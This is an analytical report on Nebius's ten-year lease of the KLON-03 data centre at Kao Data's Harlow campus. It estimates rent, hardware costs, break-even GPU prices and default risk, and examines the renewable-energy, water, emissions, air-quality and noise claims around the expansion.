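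At £32 million a year, the rent would total £320 million over ten years. Leases usually include annual increases, and at 3 per cent a year the total would be about £365 million. Nebius may have negotiated a discount for taking so much space, but it may also be paying extra for liquid cooling. Infratil says that shortages of land and power around London are supporting prices. Electricity is extra, and could easily cost Nebius as much as the rent.

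The estimate also depends on what the 22 MW covers. In August, months after the deal, Infratil still listed KLON-03's capacity as 17.6 MW. That figure may be out of date, or some of Nebius's machines may be going in the campus's older buildings. If Nebius is renting only 17.6 MW, the rent would be nearer £26 million a year.

If Kao Data keeps 74 per cent of the rent, as CDC does, it would have about £24 million a year left after running costs. Before interest, that would repay a £172 million building in a little over seven years and a £220 million one in a little over nine. The first lease would therefore return Kao Data's money with only a modest profit. Much of the total profit would have to come from what Nebius or another tenant pays after 2037.

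### Estimating the cost of the computers

The simplest estimate divides Nebius's whole UK investment by the power it mentioned in the same announcement:

£1.7 billion ÷ 65 MW = about £26 million per megawatt

£26 million × 22 MW = about £575 million

This estimate assumes that the £1.7 billion and the 65 MW cover the same sites. If the 65 MW includes the 16 MW that Nebius already had at Longcross but the £1.7 billion doesn't, the money covers only 49 MW. The cost then rises to about £35 million a megawatt, or about £760 million for Harlow. Leaving out all 19 MW at Longcross raises the Harlow figure to about £810 million.

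Even £575 million is £57,500 for each of the 10,000 GPUs that Harlow could hold. That has to cover the network, storage and ordinary servers as well as the GPUs. Nebius hasn't explained how it arrived at the £1.7 billion, so the £575 million may also include some rent and other running costs, in which case the computers will cost less than estimated.

### A ten-year lease and five-year chips

Nebius has promised to pay rent for ten years, but its forecasts spread the cost of its computing hardware over five. Other companies use four to six years. The period affects how much of the cost counts against each year's profit, but not how much cash a company spends. The right period depends on how long customers will pay for ageing chips.

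Customers usually commit for even less time. Those who rent GPUs by the hour can leave at any time, and reservations often last from a few months to three years. Even Meta's $3 billion agreement with Nebius, made in November 2025, runs for only five years. Nebius hasn't announced a long-term customer for Harlow, so it may have to find new customers for the same halls several times before the lease ends.

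Around 2032, Nebius will also have to decide whether to replace the first chips. Replacing them all might cost as much as the original set. If it keeps the old ones, it will still owe Kao Data about £160 million for the final five years, while competitors offer newer chips that do more work for the same electricity. Old GPUs may still be useful for inference with smaller models, though probably at a much lower price.

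### If GPU rental prices fall

If Nebius rented out all 10,000 GPUs by the hour and found customers for 75 per cent of the available time, it would sell about 66 million GPU hours a year. At an assumed £3 an hour, this would bring in about £197 million.

On the other side are £32 million of rent, an assumed £30 million for electricity and the yearly share of the £575 million of computers. The price at which Nebius breaks even depends heavily on how long the chips last:

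| Useful life of the computers | Yearly share of their cost | Total yearly cost | Break-even price per GPU hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | £144 million | £206 million | £3.13 |
| 5 years | £115 million | £177 million | £2.69 |
| 6 years | £96 million | £158 million | £2.40 |

If the hardware lasts five years, Nebius makes about £20 million a year at £3 an hour. A 20 per cent fall in the price, to £2.40, would turn that into a loss of about £20 million. Nebius would also lose money at £3 if the hardware lasted four years. These figures leave out staff, software and interest, so the real break-even prices would be higher. But they may overstate the cost of the hardware. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large buyer can own a Blackwell Ultra GPU for $2.31 an hour, which is about £2.33 per hour sold on the same assumptions.

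Nebius would have good reason to keep the machines running even at a loss. Once it has bought them, it can't recover most of the money, and its only large remaining bills are rent and electricity. Those come to £62 million a year, or about 94 pence for each GPU hour sold. At any price above that, the machines cover both bills and Nebius can keep paying Kao Data. The price of a GPU hour would have to fall by about two thirds before the rent was in doubt, provided the rest of Nebius stayed solvent.

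Token Factory customers pay by the token, which makes the calculation harder, but Nebius still carries the risk. If competitors cut their token prices, Nebius has to match them or lose work, while its rent stays the same. It could earn more per GPU than from hourly rental if it runs the models efficiently and keeps the machines busy.

If the building were late, Nebius would also lose more than Kao Data. At £3 an hour per GPU, each month without the full 10,000 GPUs would cost Nebius about £16 million in sales, equal to six months' rent. Landlords often compensate for delays with free rent, but this would cover only a small part of the lost sales.

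### Can Nebius afford it?

Harlow is a small project for Nebius. The estimated £575 million (about $760 million) is less than 3 per cent of the roughly $27 billion the company expects to invest in 2026. Nebius's ability to pay the rent for ten years therefore depends mostly on its other sites.

Nebius had revenue of $980.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly seven times as much as a year earlier, and almost all of it came from its AI cloud. Over the first nine months, it took in $1.96 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026).

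Whether Nebius is profitable depends on which costs are counted. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $465.8 million for the quarter. After depreciation and other operating costs, its operating profit was $50.4 million, as 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026) reported. Interest cost $112.5 million, more than twice the operating profit. Nebius also spent $49.5 million persuading some holders of its convertible bonds to exchange them for shares. Other items reduced the final loss to $37.5 million.

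The operating profit also depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. It is about $415 million lower than the adjusted earnings. If most of that difference is depreciation over five years, switching to four years would increase depreciation by up to $100 million a quarter and produce an operating loss.

Nebius's interest bill of $112.5 million a quarter would imply debt of roughly $9 billion at an average rate of 5 per cent. The total could well be higher, because convertible bonds often pay low rates and companies can count the interest on unfinished sites as a construction cost.

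Nebius plans to invest more in 2027, between $40 billion and $45 billion, according to 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $3.9 billion a year, so most of the money has to come from lenders, new shareholders or customers who pay in advance. In November 2025 Nebius announced a programme to sell new shares gradually at the market price, which works best while the share price is high. The shares fell sharply after the November 2026 results because investors were disappointed by the revenue forecast for the year and worried about how Nebius would fund its plans. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) also reports delays at its sites, which hold back sales while the company is still paying interest.

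Infratil's chief executive, Jason Boyes, spoke of "tighter funding markets" for the wider industry in Infratil's *Interim results for the period ended 30 September 2026*. He was arguing that his companies were better placed than their competitors, but a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars is especially exposed to tighter funding. ServerNews reported that Nebius expects to break even by the end of 2027.

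Nebius's largest contracts make the plan more credible. In March 2026 it announced a further five-year agreement with Meta worth up to about $27 billion, nine times the size of their November 2025 agreement. Microsoft had signed a $17.4 billion contract in September 2025, Capital Brief reported. If all three contracts run for five years and Meta buys the full amount, they will bring in about $9.5 billion a year, more than twice Nebius's annualised third-quarter revenue. Both customers are very likely to pay, and lenders will accept contracts like these as support for a loan. But the contracts also make Nebius dependent on two companies that build their own data centres and might not renew. When the contracts end, Harlow's lease would still have about half its term to run.

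### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia has invested $2 billion in Nebius, which spends much of its money on Nvidia's chips. Critics of such deals worry that the supplier is paying for its own sales, so its revenue overstates demand. Telecoms equipment makers did something similar in the late 1990s, when they lent customers the money to buy their equipment. Many of those customers later went bankrupt, and the suppliers lost the loans and the future orders.

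The deal is also cheap for Nvidia, which keeps roughly 70 to 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make its products. If the whole $2 billion came back as orders, it would recover about $1.4–1.5 billion as gross profit and still own the shares.

The counterargument is that Nvidia's $2 billion is too little to create Nebius's demand, since it would cover about 7 per cent of the company's planned investment for 2026 alone. Microsoft and Meta are paying for computing they intend to use, and neither needs Nvidia's money to pay for it. Nvidia also bought shares, whereas the telecoms suppliers made loans, so Nebius does not have to repay Nvidia's investment if business is bad.

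The figures make the reply convincing for Nebius. But Nvidia's support probably also helps Nebius borrow from others, who may assume that Nvidia would rescue it or keep supplying it with scarce chips. Nvidia has not publicly promised a rescue. It has also invested in other AI cloud companies, including CoreWeave, so a general fall in demand would reduce its sales and the value of its investments at the same time. Kao Data would be wrong to treat the $2 billion as a guarantee that its rent will be paid.

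### If Nebius stops paying

Kao Data depends on Nebius far more than Nebius depends on Kao Data. The estimated rent is about 1 per cent of Nebius's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nebius accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the capacity Kao Data has running or under construction, nearly all of which is under contract. The lease might leave Kao Data £24 million a year after running costs, five times what the whole company earned in the year to March 2026.

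CDC has a safer set of tenants. More than 90 per cent of its revenue comes from customers with investment-grade credit ratings, and its leases last about 27 years on average if tenants use their options to extend. Kao Data's ten-year contract is with Nebius, which returned to the stock market in October 2024 and is borrowing heavily to grow.

Landlords can protect themselves with a deposit, or with a guarantee from a bank or the tenant's parent company. Kao Data hasn't said which of these it has, or which Nebius company signed the lease. Nebius could have used a British subsidiary with few assets of its own. Without a guarantee from the parent company, Kao Data might then have no claim on the rest of the group.

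If Nebius failed, its lenders might have first claim on the GPUs. They could sell the machines or find another cloud company to take over the halls with everything still in place. Kao Data would much prefer a new operator, which could start paying rent almost immediately. If the halls were cleared and stood empty for 18 months, Kao Data would lose about £48 million in rent while still paying interest on its loans.

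Kao Data should find a replacement tenant fairly easily in today's market, because Harlow has a working grid connection and sites near London with power are scarce. But Nebius is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing has collapsed, and its competitors would then be giving up space too. Kao Data could offer the space to ordinary cloud companies, though some of them would want more air cooling than a building designed around liquid-cooled racks can provide.

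### If newer chips need a different building

Kao Data could also face a large bill even if Nebius does well. KLON-03's published limit is 130 kW a rack, but a Vera Rubin rack can draw 227 kW, and Nvidia has shown plans for racks of about 600 kW. Just 36 of those would use nearly all of the 22 MW, leaving most of the floor space empty, and each would need much heavier cables and wider pipes than the building was designed for.

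Nebius would probably want such a change when it replaces its first chips, with only about five years left on the lease. If the work cost a fifth of the original £172 million, it would come to about £34 million, or roughly one year's rent. Kao Data would be reluctant to pay that without a longer commitment from Nebius, which would itself be reluctant to pay for improvements to a building it might soon leave. An obvious compromise would be for Kao Data to do the work in return for a longer lease or a higher rent, but the companies haven't said whether the contract already settles this.

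Denser racks can also help a landlord. Infratil reports that CDC is using them to fit more capacity into its existing buildings, which earns more rent from the same property. Kao Data could do this at Harlow only if it had more grid power and cooling to sell, since KLON-03's standby generators leave little room above 22 MW. Otherwise it would pay to rebuild the halls for a tenant that still rents the same number of megawatts.

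## Do the claims about renewable power and water hold up?

When Kao Data announced the Nebius deal, it said the Harlow campus runs on 100 per cent renewable energy and that liquid cooling would minimise water use. The energy claim is true only in accounting terms. Kao Data's supplier provides certificates for British renewable generation equal to the electricity Kao Data uses, but that electricity comes from the ordinary grid, where gas plants generate much of the supply. The water claim is probably right about the building itself, though Kao Data has published no measurements for KLON-03.

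### How much electricity it will use

Running 22 MW of computers at full power all year would take:

22 MW × 8,760 hours = about 193 gigawatt hours (GWh)

At a PUE of 1.2, the lowest that Kao Data advertises, cooling and other overhead would raise the total to about 231 GWh. A typical British home uses about 2,700 kilowatt hours (kWh) a year, so that is enough for about 86,000 homes, more than twice the number in Harlow. The deployment would also nearly triple Kao Data's consumption, which was 123 GWh across all its sites in 2024-25.

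A PUE of 1.2 may be optimistic. Kao Data's sustainability report lists measured PUEs of 1.27 for KLON-01 and 1.63 for KLON-02, which was still filling up. At 1.27, KLON-03 would use about 245 GWh. Kao Data (2025) promised to guarantee customers a PUE by contract in the new building but didn't publish the number.

Real use will still be well below these totals, because Nebius will fill the halls in stages and won't keep every GPU busy. At the 60 to 80 per cent load that Epoch AI considers typical of large AI data centres, KLON-03 would use between 139 and 185 GWh a year. HDR put the load on the older KLON-01 building at only about 30 per cent in March 2025, some six years after Kao Data finished it. Nebius should fill KLON-03 faster, since it loses money on every idle hall.

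### What "100% renewable" means

No supplier can send a wind farm's electricity to one particular building through the public grid, so KLON-03 will get the same mix as its neighbours. NESO, which operates the national electricity system, reports in *Britain's Energy Explained* that the 2025 mix was 29.7 per cent wind, 26.8 per cent gas, 15.1 per cent imports and 11.8 per cent nuclear, with smaller sources making up the rest.

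A company can still call its electricity renewable if its supplier matches it with certificates. The energy regulator Ofgem issues one certificate, called a Renewable Energy Guarantee of Origin (REGO), for each megawatt hour a renewable generator produces. The supplier acquires enough certificates to cover the customer's consumption and retires them so nobody else can claim the same megawatt hours. But generators can sell certificates separately from the electricity, so a supplier could buy power from a gas plant, add certificates from a wind farm and sell the electricity as renewable.

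A power purchase agreement is a stronger commitment, in which the buyer agrees to take a generator's output, usually for several years and on agreed price terms. *Evolve Energy, Shell sign Race Bank wind PPA through 2035* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a British supplier's agreement to buy about 112 GWh a year from the Race Bank offshore wind farm. Race Bank was already running, so the agreement didn't create a new wind farm. An agreement signed before construction can lead to a new one, because the developer can show lenders a guaranteed income. S&P Global reported that Google's 2025 contract with a utility in Arkansas will support the development of 600 MW of solar power and 350 MW of batteries.

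Suppliers also differ in how closely they match generation to use, and most compare totals over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 20 megawatt hours every hour, and its share of a wind farm produces 40 in one hour on a windy night and nothing in one hour on a still evening. The totals for the two hours match, but gas plants probably supply much of the power on the still evening. Hourly matching would score the data centre at 50 per cent.

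The difference is large in Britain because the grid's emissions vary so much with the weather. In January 2026 they averaged 144 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh and fell as low as 42 grams, according to NESO's *Britain's Energy Explained* (2026).

### The contract with Shell Energy

On 1 July 2026, three weeks after the Nebius announcement, Shell Energy (2026) said it had renewed its agreement with Kao Data. Shell describes a supply agreement with certificates from named British sites, not a power purchase agreement between Kao Data and a wind farm. It has supplied around 140 GWh a year since 2022. Since 2025, some of the certificates have come from Dogger Bank, a very large wind farm still under construction in the North Sea. Another Shell company buys about a fifth of the wind farm's output.

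Shell explains in a footnote that the certificates show where renewable generation took place "without implying the physical delivery of power from a named generation asset". Kao Data has often been less careful. In *10 Highlights from our latest 2024–25 ESG Report*, it said that Dogger Bank would "directly" back its supply. A quote from Kao Data's James Lewis also appears in two versions. In the accurate one, from Shell's release, he says the agreement allows customers' demand to "be matched with" renewable generation. On Shell Energy's *Customer stories* page, he says customers "remain powered by" it.

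Neither company has published the new agreement's length, price or volume. Kao Data's previous extension lasted one year, from April 2025 to March 2026. If the new one is as short, Kao Data will have to renew it many times to keep its claim true throughout Nebius's ten-year lease. It will also need roughly twice as much renewable supply. Adding KLON-03 at 60 to 80 per cent load to the company's 2024-25 consumption gives 262 to 308 GWh a year. Shell should be able to provide that, since a fifth of Dogger Bank's output will be more than 3,000 GWh a year once all 3.6 GW of turbines are running.

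Neither company mentions hourly matching either, although Shell is already working on it for Google. pv magazine's *Google selects Shell as its renewable energy manager in the UK* reports that Google expects its British operations to run on about 95 per cent carbon-free energy in 2026, and that Shell will help it close the remaining hourly gap.

### Do the certificates add any wind power?

Certificates give renewable generators some extra income, and demand from companies like Kao Data pushes up the price. If enough buyers insist on them, new wind farms become a slightly better investment. Kao Data's certificates are better than the most basic kind because the company can name the British site they come from. Kao Data is also ahead of the schedule in the industry's own Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, which sets targets of 75 per cent renewable or hourly carbon-free energy by the end of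 2025 and 100 per cent by 2030.

Critics reply that the extra income is too small and uncertain to get anything built. At an assumed £5 a certificate, covering 231 GWh would cost about £1.2 million a year, or 4 per cent of an assumed £30 million electricity bill. A developer deciding whether to spend billions of pounds can't rely on income like that, especially from customers who may leave after a year.

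The criticism is convincing in this case. On Kao Data's *Sustainability & ESG* page, its finance chief says "new, renewable capacity" at a specific British site matches all the company's power. The turbines at Dogger Bank are new, but the owners won a government price guarantee in 2019 and were building the wind farm years before Kao Data switched to the wind farm's certificates, so they would have built it without Kao Data.

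Kao Data could do more by signing a long-term agreement to buy power from a project that still needs finance. It is large enough to do this, since it already buys more electricity each year than the British supplier will take from Race Bank. Its low earnings might worry a developer, though a ten-year contract with Nebius should help. Its sustainability page also lists a partnership with Downing Renewable Developments to build a solar farm, which could add new generation. Neither Kao Data's June release nor Shell's July release mentions it.

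### Carbon emissions, counted both ways

Companies can report the emissions from their electricity by contract or by location. The contract method uses the supply they pay for, so electricity with REGOs counts as zero. The location method uses the average emissions of the local grid. Kao Data publishes both figures. Its location-based total for 2024-25 was about 25,200 tonnes across all its sites, including emissions from the electricity used by its tenants' computers.

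Carbon Brief's *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025* puts average emissions at 126 grams per kWh for that year, slightly up from 124 in 2024. Applied to KLON-03 at a PUE of 1.2, the methods give:

| How the electricity is counted | Emissions per kWh | Full load, 231 GWh | At 60–80% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contract, with certificates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UK average, 2025 | 126 g | 29,000 tonnes | 17,000–23,000 tonnes |
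| Official UK factor for company reports, 2026 | 131 g | 30,000 tonnes | 18,000–24,000 tonnes |
| If gas plants met all the extra demand | About 400 g | 93,000 tonnes | 56,000–74,000 tonnes |

The official factor has fallen, which could make Kao Data's next figures look better than they should. It was 177 grams in 2025, according to EMEX's *Why transparency on emissions matters more than ever*. The UK Government's *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* cuts it by 26 per cent but also introduces a new method of calculation. A full KLON-03 would have counted as about 41,000 tonnes with the 2025 factor.

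The gas figure is an upper limit. Wind farms and nuclear plants normally produce all they can, so when a new data centre switches on, gas plants often supply the extra power. Over ten years, developers will build wind and solar farms partly in response to growing demand, which lowers the real effect. A reasonable estimate of a busy building's share of the grid's emissions is around 20,000 tonnes a year.

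Even under contract-based accounting, the whole site's emissions won't be exactly zero. Kao Data's cooling equipment leaked 202 kg of refrigerant in 2024-25, with the same warming effect as 289 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company's fuel use accounted for only 64 tonnes. KLON-03's chillers could leak too, though probably only enough to add about 1 per cent to the location-based emissions figure.

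### How much water the building will use

A data centre's water use depends mainly on how it releases heat outdoors, so liquid cooling doesn't save water by itself. KLON-03's pipes and chillers are sealed, so almost no water evaporates and Kao Data only has to replace what escapes through leaks and maintenance.

An evaporative system cools by letting water evaporate. Each litre carries away about 0.68 kWh of heat, so removing all the heat from 22 MW of computers this way would take about 283 million litres a year. The University of Oxford's *The true cost of water guzzling data centres* gives a figure for traditional systems that works out at about twice as much. Operators also have to drain some water regularly to stop minerals building up, which probably explains part of the gap. But evaporation often saves electricity because it replaces some or all of the work of the chillers' compressors.

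Some designs combine the two methods. Vertiv's brochure *Liebert AFC 500 to 1700 kW* describes a chiller that draws air through wet pads, which cools the air and makes the chiller more efficient. Kao Data hasn't published the model of chiller at KLON-03, but its water figures are too low for a chiller that uses wet pads.

Those figures come from Kao Data's *How much water does an AI data centre actually use?*, an infographic about the original 17.6 MW design. Kao Data fills the loop once with 170,000 litres of water and 80,000 litres of glycol, an antifreeze, and expects to reuse them for 20 years. An average family of four uses 170,000 litres of water in 13 months.

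The claim is a little optimistic, since it implies that the loop will need no topping up for two decades. Pure DC's *Designing data centres to minimise water use* (2025) describes a similar system at another operator, which needs minor top-ups and uses less than 0.001 litres per kWh. Kao Data's figure implies about a twentieth of that. The infographic is also unreliable on computing. It gives 17.6 MW as enough for 32,000 GPUs, or 550 watts each, but one Blackwell Ultra GPU can draw more than twice as much.

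Kao Data has measured water use in its two older Harlow buildings, which makes a useful comparison:

| Cooling system | Litres per kWh used by the computers | Litres a year for 22 MW at full load |
|---|---|---|
| KLON-03, as Kao Data describes the design | 0.00006 | 11,000 |
| Pure DC's closed loop | Under 0.001 | Under 193,000 |
| KLON-02, measured in 2024-25 | 0.33 | 64 million |
| KLON-01, measured in 2024-25 | 0.57 | 110 million |
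| Evaporation removing all the heat | 1.5 | 283 million |

Even if KLON-03 needs 20 times as much water as Kao Data says, it would use a tiny fraction of what KLON-01's cooling system would need for the same computers. Kao Data's sites used 15.7 million litres of drinking water in total in 2024-25, so cooling 22 MW with KLON-01's system would have increased the company's consumption to several times that amount.

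For now, the claim is based on the building's design, not on measurements. Kao Data has published no operating water or PUE figures for KLON-03, which was still being fitted out in August. Spencer Lamb told Data Centre Magazine that month that the commitment to reducing water use "is designed into every facility from the outset". In its sustainability report, Kao Data rated its own progress on water as "lagging", partly because it hadn't yet set a target.

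### Water used at power stations

Kao Data's figures also leave out the water that power stations use to generate electricity. Engadget's *Why do AI data centers use so many resources?* explains that this is often the larger part of a data centre's total water use. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water, but gas, nuclear and biomass plants boil it to drive turbines, and many evaporate more to cool the steam.

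Gas, nuclear and biomass supplied about 45 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2025. If those plants evaporated an average of one litre per kWh, generating KLON-03's 231 GWh would evaporate about 105 million litres a year, nearly as much as KLON-01's cooling would use on site. Fresh water use is probably lower, because Britain's nuclear stations and some of its gas plants use sea water. But it is almost certainly far more than the building itself will use, and the chillers' extra electricity use adds to it. The objection to the carbon claim would also apply if Kao Data argued that its certificates reduce this figure to nearly zero.

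### What happens to the heat

Kao Data has announced no plan to use the heat from KLON-03. The company said in its sustainability report that it reuses none of the energy supplied to its sites.

Two weeks after the Nebius announcement, Kao Data's *Data centre heat reuse has a “squeezed middle” problem* explained why mid-sized data centres struggle to reuse their heat. Liquid cooling can deliver water at 45 to 70 degrees, which is hot enough for a district heating network with little extra work. But a site of 5 to 40 MW produces far too much heat for a swimming pool, and most British towns have no network to take it. Kao Data adds that AI workloads make the supply of heat erratic and that colocation buildings can take years to fill.

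The lack of a network is an obstacle, but the other two objections are weaker at Harlow. One tenant has reserved the space for ten years and plans to use it mainly for inference, which Kao Data describes as steadier than training. A hot water tank could smooth out much of the remaining variation, but someone would have to pay for it.

The rules are also looser in Britain than in the EU, where data centres above 1 MW must recover their waste heat or show that doing so isn't feasible. Germany requires some data centres to reuse at least 10 per cent from July 2026. The UK's Energy Act 2023 allows for heat network zones, and data centres inside one may eventually have to supply heat, according to *Data centres*, a guide for investors by the law firm Burges Salmon.

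The first large British scheme, the Old Oak and Park Royal Energy Network in west London, will take 17 MW of heat from two data centre sites, less than a full KLON-03 would produce. It has £36 million of government funding and should eventually supply as many as 25,000 homes. Kao Data also plans to build at Park Royal, so it may find a customer for its heat there before it does in Harlow.

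## What does the expansion mean for people living near the campus?

People living near the campus probably won't notice much from the new generators in a normal year. Routine tests should keep air quality within health limits and make little noise, according to *Permitting Decisions* (2026), the Environment Agency's explanation of why it approved the generators. A power cut lasting several days would be far worse, since all 25 engines could run day and night, but it is very unlikely. KLON-03's cooling equipment runs all the time, and its noise is harder to judge because the noise study for the permit left it out.

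HDR, the consultancy that prepared the permit application, puts the nearest homes and a school at Church Langley about 200 metres from the campus. Larger residential areas begin about 230 metres to the south and 300 metres to the north-west, according to Sweco's noise study.

### What the permit allows

The Agency granted the permit on 3 June 2026, five days before Kao Data named Nebius as its tenant. The number of standby generators rises from 8 to 25, and their combined thermal input, the energy in the fuel they burn at full power, from about 36 to 152 MW. The engines turn about 40 per cent of that, roughly 60 MW, into electricity, and the rest becomes heat.

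KLON-03's 11 generators account for about three quarters of the increase. The other six new generators serve KLON-01 and KLON-02, so Kao Data would probably have wanted them even without Nebius.

Kao Data started some of its new generators before it received the permit. It began commissioning them in July 2025, the month the Agency accepted its application as complete, and a local officer gave it temporary cover until the decision. HDR's timetable suggests the first were at KLON-02.

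The Environment Agency set no limits on the pollutants in the generators' exhaust because the rules exempt standby engines that run for less than 500 hours a year. It capped emergency running at 500 hours a year, counting any hour in which at least one engine powers the site. Kao Data is unlikely ever to reach that cap, which is almost 21 days, because the local grid's reliability figures imply only seconds without power in a year. A ban on exporting the generators' electricity to the grid probably does more to limit their use, because Kao Data can't earn money by running them when power prices are high.

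Kao Data still has to measure each engine's emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide every 1,500 hours of running or every five years, whichever comes first. An engine that runs only for tests would take more than a century to reach 1,500 hours, so the five-year interval would apply.

### Exhaust treatment and fuel

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that includes nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. Fifteen of the 25 generators have a treatment system called selective catalytic reduction, which sprays a urea solution into the hot exhaust. The urea forms ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to produce nitrogen and water. According to HDR's figures, the treated exhaust contains about a quarter of the nitrogen oxides that the Agency accepts from a new standby engine.

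All 11 engines at KLON-03 and four of the seven at KLON-02 have this treatment, but none of the seven at KLON-01 do. The catalyst works only once it is hot. Kao Data's *Air Quality Impact Assessment* (2025) assumes that warming up takes 15 minutes, so the exhaust would be untreated for the first half of a 30-minute test.

The generators currently burn HVO, the diesel substitute. The permit also allows gas oil, a form of diesel for machinery, as long as it contains almost no sulphur. Kao Data could switch to this fossil fuel if HVO became scarce or expensive. The air quality results would still hold, because Kao Data's consultants assumed gas oil throughout.

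The choice of fuel has little effect on the campus's carbon emissions. Tests at KLON-03 would burn very roughly 40,000 litres a year. If that fuel were ordinary diesel, it would emit about 110 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with around 20,000 tonnes for the building's share of grid emissions.

### Routine tests

Kao Data has to test the generators regularly, on weekdays between 9am and 5pm:

| Test | How often | Duration | Engines running |
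|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness test | Monthly, for 11 months of the year | 1 hour | One at a time |
| Service test | Once a year | 2 hours | One at a time |
| Simulated power cut | Once a year for each building | 30 minutes | All those at one building |

The Agency describes all three as running at about 30 per cent of full power. Each of the 25 engines runs for 13.5 hours a year. If Kao Data tests them one at a time, at least one will be running for about 325 hours a year, or roughly one in six weekday working hours. In the 2025 application, all the engines at a building ran together for the monthly test, which would be louder but finish much sooner.

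Pollution from these tests should stay below the legal limits. Kao Data's February 2025 study predicted that one-hour nitrogen dioxide levels would peak at 72 micrograms per cubic metre when single engines are tested, and at 151 when all the engines at one building run together. Both figures include existing pollution and are below the UK standard of 200. The real levels should be lower, because the study assumed full power for the single-engine tests and half power for the simulated power cuts.

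The peaks came mainly from KLON-01's untreated engines, so KLON-03 adds less to local pollution than you might expect from its size. Over a year, the generators would add about 1.2 micrograms to an existing level of up to 15.2. The standard is 40. Kao Data revised the study twice in 2026, so the final figures may differ. However, the Agency used its own model and reached the same conclusion about routine tests.

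The result for Markhall Wood, an ancient woodland about 300 metres away, was less clear. Kao Data's consultants predicted that routine tests could raise the wood's daily average for nitrogen oxides by up to 80.1 micrograms. They compared this with a threshold of 75 for harm to plants, but the Environment Agency decided the correct threshold there was 200. The lower threshold generally applies where ozone or sulphur dioxide already stresses plants.

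The consultants also said that pollution in the wood would exceed 75 only rarely. This would happen when KLON-02's engines run in a north-westerly wind and the air flowing over the buildings drags their exhaust towards the ground. KLON-03 wasn't the cause either. The 80.1 figure doesn't include existing pollution, but adding a typical background level would still leave the total far below 200.

### If the power failed for three days

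Kao Data also modelled an emergency in which all 25 engines run at full power for 72 hours. The modelled nitrogen dioxide level near the school reached 407 micrograms per cubic metre in the worst hour, twice the standard. The engines contributed 376 micrograms of that, and existing pollution contributed the rest.

The Agency's own check found no breach for people, mainly because of how it treated the chemistry. Most of the nitrogen oxides leave the exhaust as nitric oxide, which turns into nitrogen dioxide as it mixes with ozone in the air. Within about 500 metres there is little time for this to happen, so the Agency assumed that only 15 per cent of the nitrogen oxides would be nitrogen dioxide. Kao Data's consultants said that they had used the same figure, but the Agency concluded from their results that they had probably used 35 per cent. Correcting the 2025 result for this gives:

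376 × 15 ÷ 35 = 161 micrograms from the engines

161 + 30 of existing pollution = 191 micrograms

That is just below the standard of 200. But the emergency test is deliberately severe, since it has the spare generators running at full power too. KLON-03 needs only nine of its 11 generators to carry its maximum load.

Kao Data argued that a breach was very unlikely even with its higher figure. The standard allows 18 hours above 200 in a year, so at least 19 of the power cut's 72 hours would have to coincide with weather that traps pollution near the ground. The consultants put the probability at under 1 per cent. They treated the 72 hours as scattered randomly through the year, then multiplied the result by 2.5 to allow for the hours being consecutive. That is a rough correction, as still weather can last for days. However, the calculation appears to assume that a three-day power cut happens,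 which is itself very rare.

Nearby wildlife sites would be affected more than people. The Agency found that nitrogen oxides could exceed even the higher threshold of 200 if a long power cut coincided with the worst weather.

The UK Health Security Agency, the government's public health body, raised the possible nitrogen dioxide breach when the regulator consulted it. It suggested monitoring the air at the site boundary, testing only in favourable weather and never testing all three buildings within 24 hours. It also pointed out that nobody had modelled the ammonia that can escape from the exhaust treatment.

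The Environment Agency replied that the engines run too little for ammonia to matter much and that Kao Data would stagger its tests. It also told the company to consider air monitors in its plan for long power cuts. The agency didn't address the suggestion about the weather in its published reply. That precaution would be easy to take, since Kao Data could usually move a one-hour test to another day.

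### How loud will it be?

Sweco compared the generators' noise with the normal background level outside nearby homes. An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. These are its predictions for the worst-affected home:

| What is running | Generator noise | Normal background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 KLON-03 engines, monthly test | 51 dB | 49 dB | +2 dB |
| One KLON-03 engine in a full-load test | 59 dB | 49 dB | +10 dB |
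| All 25 engines in a daytime power cut | 62 dB | 49 dB | +13 dB |
| All 25 engines in a night-time power cut | 62 dB | 38 dB | +24 dB |

The monthly tests should be quieter than this if Kao Data runs one engine at a time. A single engine is about 10 decibels quieter than 11 together, so residents might not hear it over the traffic.

The full-load test is more of a problem. Technicians connect the engine to a load bank, a large electric heater with fans, which makes most of the noise. This test isn't in the Agency's main schedule, but the permit includes arrangements for it, so neighbours should expect to hear it.

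Sweco assumed the worst position for the load bank, 80 metres from the nearest home. Placing it behind the generators, at least 105 metres from that home and 180 metres from the next, would make a serious disturbance unlikely. The Agency asked for a noise management plan because of these predictions, and Kao Data must now follow it. The Agency knew of no earlier complaints about noise from the campus's generators.

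During a night-time power cut, noise from the campus would be about five times as loud as the normal background at the worst-affected home, enough to wake many people. During a daytime power cut, the noise would be 10 decibels above the background at the primary school, which would be noticeable.

The permit documents contain little evidence about everyday noise. HDR described Sweco's study as covering the chillers, but Sweco said it had assessed only the generators and the load bank. KLON-03's chillers and fans must remove the heat from 22 MW of computers around the clock, and the building appears to be the closest of the three to the worst-affected home.

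Cooling noise from KLON-03 could affect the nearest homes. Sweco's measurements show that the background level at one point near the data centres rose between 2021 and 2024, from 44 to 51 decibels by day and from 36 to 41 at night. Sweco attributed this to KLON-01 and KLON-02 but found no consistent increase farther away, which is reassuring for most residents. The permit's noise conditions apply to the generators, so anyone disturbed by the chillers would probably have to complain to Harlow Council, which can order a business to stop a noise nuisance.

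### The fuel-spill risk at KLON-01

The campus can store about 919,000 litres of fuel. The tanks have double walls and leak alarms, so a spill is most likely while a driver is filling one. HDR rated refuelling a medium risk, the highest rating it gave to any hazard. It expects no more than two deliveries a year.

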